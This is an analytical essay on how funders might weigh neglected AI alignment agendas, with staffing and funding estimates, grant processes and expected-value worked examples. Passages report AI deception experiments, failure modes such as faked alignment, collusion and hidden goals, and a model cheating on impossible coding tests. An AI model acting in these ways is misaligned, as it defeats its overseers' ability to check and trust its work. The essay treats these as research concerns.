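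AE Studio supports its strategy by calculating that if 100 neglected approaches each independently have a 1% chance of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 1%. With a 0.1% chance for each approach, it falls to about 10%. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because many approaches would fail together if, for example, future AI works quite differently from today's. The calculation also assumes that somebody explores every approach well enough to find out whether it is crucial, but Shallow Review's *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* estimates that about 15 people work on the whole programme.

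The same entry lists three papers. The one closest to the original plan tests "self-other overlap", an idea taken from research on empathy. AE Studio's researchers trained language models to have more similar internal activity when processing text about themselves and text about others. In a scenario where a model could mislead a burglar about which room held something valuable, one small model's rate of deceptive answers fell from about 74% to 17%. Two larger models' rates fell from 100% to below 10%. The result is promising for a small team, but the test was narrow and the models were much weaker than today's best. A model could also learn to answer honestly in scenarios like these without becoming more honest in general.

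The other two papers are a physics-inspired analysis of language models and a study of when such models report subjective experiences. Three papers are too few to judge the strategy by. AE Studio also favours methods that make AI more capable as well as safer, which companies would have a commercial reason to adopt. This commercial incentive makes success more useful, but it also makes the methods less likely to stay neglected if AE Studio does nothing. Its researchers acknowledge that some approaches are neglected for good reasons.

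### Where the people are

Arb Research's estimates give a rough picture of how alignment researchers divide themselves between agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 | Publications listed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting models in training so that they behave better | Over 500 "in some sense" | 18 |
| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
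| Control (getting safe work from AI that may be hostile) | 5–50 | 22 |
| AE Studio's neglected approaches | 15 | 3 |
| Tiling agents (keeping goals stable when an AI modifies itself) | 1–10 | 4 |
| Brain-like AI safety | 1–5 | 6 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents) | 3 | 6 |
| Agent foundations | No estimate | 10 |

These numbers are very rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each agenda, used only public information, and warns that it mostly captures work that is already easy to write papers about. That probably makes unpopular agendas look smaller than they are. Some people also work on several agendas, and the high estimate for control is ten times the low one.

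The contrast would hold even if the estimates were far off. Shallow Review lists nine theoretical agendas, and its estimates for eight of them total between 14 and 73 people. Even the high figure is below the low estimate for reverse engineering alone. Work on agent foundations has continued since it left MIRI, with Demski among the researchers listed, but it is done by individuals and very small groups. If such work needs a critical mass, as in one of Kitcher's models, most of these agendas may have too few people to show what they could achieve.

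Brain-like AI safety is a small agenda whose value depends on a disputed view of AI. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) argues that human intelligence comes mainly from a learning algorithm centred on the cortex, which is different from language models and more powerful. He expects the greatest danger to come from AI that uses a similar algorithm. Much of the research on language models is aimed at the wrong kind of system if he is right, though his own research probably matters much less if he is wrong. The Astera Institute funds this agenda, so for now it doesn't need support from the field's main funders.

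### Where the money is

Estimates based on public information in mid-2026 suggest that philanthropic spending on AI safety was growing very quickly. The next table shows eight of the funders and covers policy and training as well as technical research.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
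| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |

These sums total about $540 million in 2025 and nearly $1.8 billion in 2026, but some money passes through two funders and is counted twice. The 2026 figures are especially uncertain. Longview's, for example, comes from doubling the increase it reported for the first half of the year. The largest entry, Coefficient Giving's, is hard to reconcile with its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), where it warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. If that giving stayed at $400 million, the 2026 total would be closer to $1.2 billion. None of these figures includes what AI companies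 spend on their own safety research.

Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The letter explains that better AI models had made safety experiments easier, so the main obstacles to progress were now funding and talent rather than a shortage of useful research paradigms. This is a reasonable argument for expanding experimental work, but it could leave less room for agendas whose supporters think the existing paradigms are wrong. Coefficient Giving does fund some theory, including the learning-theoretic agenda.

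The letter also says the organisation wants to keep making "occasionally weird-seeming bets". One of its examples is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme that now takes about 100 people at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. The grant looks excellent in hindsight, but annual letters tend to feature the small bets that succeeded, and this one doesn't say how many similar bets failed.

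None of the funders in the table publishes its spending by agenda in a comparable form, so outsiders cannot tell whether unpopular alignment research receives 1% of the money or 10%.

### Letting individual evaluators decide

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has a process designed to support projects that at least one evaluator strongly favours. It works in several steps:

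1. Each evaluator studies the applications and draws a curve for each organisation, showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly the value of further dollars falls.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and can revise their curves.
3. A computer program gives each evaluator an imaginary budget. They take turns giving a small amount to whichever organisation their own curves rank highest at that moment, counting what the others have already given.
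4. The donor decides how much to trust each evaluator, which determines the size of their budgets, and makes the final decision on grants.

An invented example shows how this process differs from ranking projects by their mean score. Three evaluators have $1 million each. Two think project X is worthless, while the third values its first dollar at 10, with the value falling steadily to zero at $1 million. All three value project Y's first dollar at 4. A panel that ranked the projects by mean score would put Y first, because Y averages 4 and X averages 3.3. In this process, the third evaluator gives X $600,000 before its next dollar is worth as little as Y's first. X therefore receives at least that much, even though the other two evaluators would have given it nothing.

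This process differs usefully from a golden ticket because an enthusiast who backs an unpopular project has less money left for other projects, and the size of the grant reflects how much the enthusiast thinks the project can use. It also gives evaluators a reason to look for good projects their colleagues have missed, since they gain little by spending on projects the others will fund anyway.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's process still depends on its evaluators' judgement. In Wang's study of conference papers, choosing those with a lone high score did about as well as a lottery. Evaluators who have discussed the applications and must spend from a limited budget may do better, as ARPA-E's programme directors perhaps did. But nobody seems to have compared the results of the fund's most divisive grants with those of its other grants. The fund is well placed to do so, because its curves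 record who supported each project and how strongly.

Lightcone Commons, which started in 2026, uses the same process but plans four rounds a year. Manifund lets individual "regrantors" make their own grant decisions, which it publishes. A researcher with an unpopular agenda can therefore sometimes get funded by convincing one person, but these three funders account for only about 3% of the 2026 total in the table above.

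## How an alignment funder can weigh an unpopular agenda

A Manifund regrantor can fund unpopular agendas without convincing anyone else, but still has to decide which ones deserve the money. The history of research on ulcers, continental drift and neural networks offers some guidance, though alignment differs from those fields in ways that matter to a funder.

### Where the comparison with past science breaks down

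Neural networks and continental drift each took 54 years to win acceptance. Geologists lost a lot of time, but they could still study the continents in 1966. An alignment method for very capable AI is of little use if it arrives after that AI is built. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that some heads of leading AI laboratories forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and that many preparations may not be ready by then, though it doesn't treat these dates as certain. But AI is already speeding up AI research, and OpenAI's chief scientist has called on companies to slow down voluntarily because of the dangers, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

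Success is also harder to see in alignment. In the Austrian ulcer trial, doctors could check whether the ulcers came back. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that nobody can safely test a very capable and possibly hostile AI in a setting where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge how much these reveal about such an AI. Most sciences eventually correct bad judgements by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, but later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, the first clear sign of a mistake could be a disaster. This worry applies much less to agendas that deal with today's models, which misbehave in ways researchers can measure.

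A failed bet in geology mostly wasted money, but an alignment agenda can do harm even if it achieves its own goals, for example by making AI more capable. Jha and colleagues write that many disagreements about what counts as progress come from different beliefs about where the danger comes from, and they advise researchers to specify which harm they hope to prevent. A funder can ask applicants to name that harm, and then ask someone who worries about a different harm whether the project would make that one worse.

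Few people can judge an unpopular alignment agenda. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, notes that the field is young, with few experts and few examples of good work. People who understand an unpopular agenda well are often working on it or have left it. A funder's job is to choose between research directions, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

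### The case for concentrating on popular agendas

A funder with little time should back the methods most likely to work on the AI that companies are building, which are mostly the popular ones. These methods produce results within months, so researchers soon find out when they are wrong. Companies can often add them to existing training without losing much performance, which matters because a method protects people only if companies adopt it. Most unpopular ideas are wrong, and nobody can wait fifty years to find out which ones are right. Experienced alignment researchers are also scarce, and spreading them over twenty agendas may leave every agenda too small to make progress. Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted MIRI's work for similar reasons, and so far they look right.

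Carlsmith gives another reason to start with research that people can check by experiment. He argues that humans could first build AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, then use it for much of the remaining work. He thinks this is easier than making a superintelligent system safe. Once AI can do the experimental research, it can test ways of checking the more philosophical research. If this plan works, delaying work on neglected theories does little harm, because automated researchers could later do decades of work on them in a short time.

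### The case for spreading the money

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on how hard alignment is, and cites Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from very easy to impossible. If alignment is easy, the popular methods will probably succeed without this funder. If the popular methods can't work at all, more money for them achieves nothing. An extra grant to an unpopular agenda matters most when the popular methods fail and something else would have worked. A short deadline strengthens this argument, because there may be no time to start a second approach after the first has failed.

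Popular agendas also have hundreds of researchers already, so one more adds little, as in the example based on Kitcher's formula. Several unpopular agendas have fewer than five people and would cost very little to sustain. The majority's low opinion of them is weaker evidence than a similar opinion in medicine, because nobody has yet tested any alignment agenda on the systems it is meant for.

The plan to have AI do the remaining alignment research might also fail. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems doing this research could produce a convincing but wrong assessment that a system is safe, even if they aren't trying to sabotage the work. The errors left after review would tend to be the ones human reviewers are worst at catching. A funder who had postponed all other research would then have no alternative to fall back on.

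A funder can act on both arguments by giving most of the money to popular agendas and using a small share to test unpopular ones. But the argument for spreading the money depends on an assumption people often leave out, that the unpopular agenda could succeed where the popular ones fail.

### Methods that fail together

Engineers usually use several protections against disaster, so that if one fails another may hold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the techniques always fail in the same circumstances.

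Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose half of each technique's 10% chance of failure comes from a single cause that defeats all ten at once. The chance of total failure is then about 5%, and adding more techniques with the same weakness won't lower it. Adding one that is immune to the shared cause but fails 40% of the time for other reasons would lower it to about 2%. A fairly unreliable technique can therefore be worth more than another reliable one that shares the others' weakness.

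Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques to find out how much the techniques have in common. Three of them train an AI on feedback, which comes from human raters in one, another AI following written rules in the second, and a supervisor weaker than the AI being trained in the third. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the activity inside a network that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result.

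They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- The technique costs so much, usually in performance, that developers don't use it.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in a sudden jump.
- The AI learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned.
- AIs that should check each other collude.
- Training on a narrow task makes the AI misbehave broadly, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code.
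- Judging an answer isn't much easier than producing it.
- The AI behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations.

In the next table, "yes" means that the technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Narrow training | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
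| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak supervisor | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The three feedback methods are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share nearly all their weaknesses, so a funder who supports all three has diversified much less than it seems. Debate and representation engineering are a better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is bad generalisation. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few weaknesses apart from their cost, which Dung and Mai think a publicly funded project might be more willing to pay than a company. They also recommend more research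 on generalisation, because bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

This analysis is useful mainly for raising the question. Dung and Mai filled in the table by reasoning from the literature, without experiments, and call the result exploratory. The table covers only some techniques and leaves out monitoring and other ways of limiting damage from a misaligned system. A "yes" doesn't indicate how likely the failure is, so nobody can calculate a correlation from the table. Some entries are also doubtful. The written analysis treats deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification, and a capability jump as a problem for Scientist AI, but the table doesn't count them as such.

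The table probably also makes untried ideas look better than they are. Human feedback is widely used, so its faults are well known, while nobody has built a state-of-the-art system with iterated amplification. An unpopular agenda will often seem to have few weaknesses because not many people have looked for them.

An unpopular agenda can fail for the same reasons as popular ones. AE Studio's work on self-other overlap is unusual, but it is still a way of training a neural network, so it could generalise badly, like most other methods. Byrnes's research on brain-like AI is a better example of diversification, because it is meant for a future in which much of the work on language models turns out to be about the wrong kind of system. A funder should ask for a specific situation in which the popular methods fail and the proposed one works.

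### Following one agenda through a decision

Suppose two researchers want to build AI systems whose goals are kept in one separate part of the network. If this worked, developers could inspect or replace the goals, but most alignment researchers think it won't work. This agenda and all the details and numbers that follow are invented.

The funder begins by finding out why the idea is unpopular. Some people call it naive, and others say it would be hard to publish. The serious objection is an experiment from three years ago, in which the rest of the network also learned the goals, so replacing the special part changed very little. The two researchers reply that their new training method penalises the rest of the network for carrying any information about the goals. The old failure is therefore evidence against the old version, and somebody can test whether the new one is better.

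The funder next checks the signs that did best in the comparison of past cases. The researchers have a specific reply to the main objection and are willing to run an experiment that could prove them wrong. They haven't yet made a surprising prediction that came true, but most good ideas haven't produced one at this stage. One of them won a prize for earlier work, which should count for little. This evidence justifies a test but not a large programme.

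The funder then looks for the best-informed supporter who isn't asking for money and the best-informed critic, who in this case ran the failed experiment. The funder asks each what result would change their mind. This is more useful than asking for a score because the answers show whether an experiment could settle any of their disagreements. The funder also asks both how the method could fail. The critic thinks an AI that learned to deceive early in training could hide its real goals elsewhere in the network. The agenda would then share a weakness with the feedback methods, though it might still help developers notice bad generalisation.

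The supporter and the critic agree on an experiment. The researchers will train small models with different goals and swap the special parts between them. If the idea is right, each model's behaviour should follow the part it receives. The pilot succeeds if this happens in at least 90% of new situations, which the critic will choose and the researchers won't see in advance.

The first grant should be just large enough to get this result, which would take two people six months and some computing, at a cost of $300,000. Granting half that amount would waste the money if it paid for a test too weak to change anyone's mind, as many tests of cold fusion were.

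Finally, the funder and the researchers agree in writing on when to stop. If the models don't reach 90% within six months, the funder won't pay for more work, however well the researchers explain the shortfall. They can still apply elsewhere or come back with a different test.

### What the pilot is worth

The funder puts the chance that the agenda is right at 5%. Success would be worth $60 million, meaning that the funder would pay up to that much for a guaranteed success, and the full programme costs $5 million. Paying for all of it at once has an expected value of

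0.05 × $60 million − $5 million = −$2 million

The funder expects the $300,000 pilot to succeed 60% of the time if the agenda is right and 10% of the time if it is wrong. Imagining 1,000 such agendas makes these odds easier to understand.

| | Right | Wrong | All | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot succeeds | 30 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| Pilot fails | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |
| All agendas | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% |

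A successful pilot raises the chance that the agenda is right from 5% to 24%. The full programme then has an expected value of 0.24 × $60 million − $5 million, or $9.4 million. Only one pilot in eight succeeds, so the staged plan is worth

0.125 × $9.4 million − $0.3 million = $0.875 million

or about $0.9 million. The pilot turns a losing bet into a good one because in most cases the funder spends $300,000 and stops.

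Most bets made under this plan will still fail. Each has an 87.5% chance of losing $300,000, a 9.5% chance of losing $5.3 million, and a 3% chance of succeeding. Even a funder who makes twenty such bets has a 54% chance of no successes, so anyone who adopts this approach should warn their donors.

The result depends on guesses, so the next table shows the expected values, in millions of dollars, when the guesses are changed one at a time.

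| Change | Full programme at once | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.00 | 0.88 |
| The chance of being right is 2% | −3.80 | −0.13 |
| The chance of being right is 20% | 7.00 | 5.90 |
| 30% of wrong agendas pass the pilot | −2.00 | −0.08 |
| Waiting for the pilot halves the value of success | −2.00 | −0.03 |
| A second, identical pilot after the first one fails | −3.63 | −0.03 |

Funding the whole agenda at once makes sense only if its chance of being right is above 8.3%, while funding a pilot first breaks even at about 2.4%. This lower threshold is the main advantage of a pilot, because nobody knows how often unpopular alignment agendas turn out to be right. If the chance is above about 16%, the funder should skip the pilot, because it would wrongly reject 40% of the good agendas.

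The table also supports stopping after one failed pilot. An identical second pilot would lose money on average even if its errors were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, so its value would be even lower.

If the full programme might speed up dangerous capabilities, the funder should also subtract the expected damage from the $9.4 million. The staged plan stops being worthwhile once that damage reaches $7 million, for example through a 10% chance of causing $70 million in damage. For some agendas, the expected damage will determine whether they are worth funding, and the funder can't learn it from a pilot on small models.

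The 60% and 10% are the least certain numbers. A funder can't estimate them from experience, because no alignment agenda has been conclusively proved right or wrong. In the example, success would show only that the method works in small models, and the funder would still have to judge whether it would work in a system capable of deceiving its developers. The best available check is to ask the supporter and the critic for their own estimates. If the critic thinks that 30% of wrong agendas would pass the test, the funder should make it harder before paying for it.

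### When there is no early test

A successful pilot justifies the full programme only if it raises the funder's estimate of the chance that the agenda is right from 5% to at least 8.3%. To do this, the pilot must be at least 1.7 times as likely to succeed if the agenda is right as if it is wrong. A pilot with a lower ratio would be worthless even if it were free, because its result couldn't change the decision.

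Much theoretical work, including MIRI's on logical induction, is hard to judge by early results, because good mathematicians can prove interesting theorems within six months whether or not the theorems will ever make AI safer. Demanding an early demonstration could even do harm, because the theorists would start working on whatever makes a good demonstration.

Sometimes making the whole programme cheaper is better. If three people could do the theoretical work for $1.5 million, with the same 5% chance of success and the same $60 million value, funding it directly would have an expected value of $1.5 million after costs. The funder could still set a date for deciding whether to continue, and ask then what the researchers have learned that the critics didn't expect. If the programme can't be made cheap and nobody can describe a useful test, the funder should usually decline, although this will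 sometimes be a mistake that the funder will probably never discover.

### Whether AI agents can run the pilots

AI agents could change these sums by doing much of the experimental work. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results. They created eight AI research tasks, including one type that involved making models resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task.

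The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert attempt at each task (plausible range 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including the expert's pay. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

A funder can't simply divide the cost of a pilot by 32. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with fast, clear scoring, which a pilot for an unusual agenda may lack. When they hid the scoring method from two models on four of the tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, though with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the human experts' submissions. The models' lack of novelty matters less for a contrarian bet than it might seem, because the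 researchers already have the unusual idea and only need someone to test it.

The models' weakness at judging results is more worrying. The best human experts measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. In the invented example, cutting the pilot's cost from $300,000 to $10,000 would raise the staged plan's value from about $0.9 million to $1.2 million, but that gain would disappear if the cheaper pilot let through more than 16% of wrong agendas instead of 10%. Most of the plan's waste comes from full programmes that follow a misleading pilot, so a funder should spend much of the saving on repeating the experiments and having someone else check them.

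Cheating could also help wrong agendas pass their tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to do honestly. Testing a wrong agenda can be similar, since there may be no honest way to pass. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of four newer models, which they partly credit to careful task design. A pilot needs the same care, including test cases that the agent running the experiments cannot see.

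OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, covers the everyday use of coding agents in AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures. In October, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not account for all of the increase.

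The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. Two people working at that rate for six months would use about $600,000 worth, twice the cost of the pilot in the example. Agents can make a fixed experiment much cheaper, but researchers who have them tend to run more experiments. A funder who wants cheap pilots should cap spending on agents.

AI agents help most with agendas whose results someone can check quickly. Carlsmith distinguishes work that tries to improve a clear metric, ordinary science and mathematics, and conceptual research that people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. He is most optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments or formal proofs can check. The invented agenda about separate goals is a good candidate for automation, and so are many odd ideas for training or monitoring models. Agent foundations benefits less,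 because people still have to judge which theorems matter.

Running every pilot with the same AI model would also weaken diversification. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems with the same training tend to make related errors, so ten agendas could all pass or fail because of the same error. Using different models and having people repeat the most important results would reduce this risk.

Cheaper experiments will probably draw more money towards agendas that are easy to test, including popular ones that AI companies already pay for. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September 2026, partly through new hires and internal transfers. A philanthropic funder can have agents pilot unpopular experimental ideas and save human experts' scarce time for theories that agents can't yet test.
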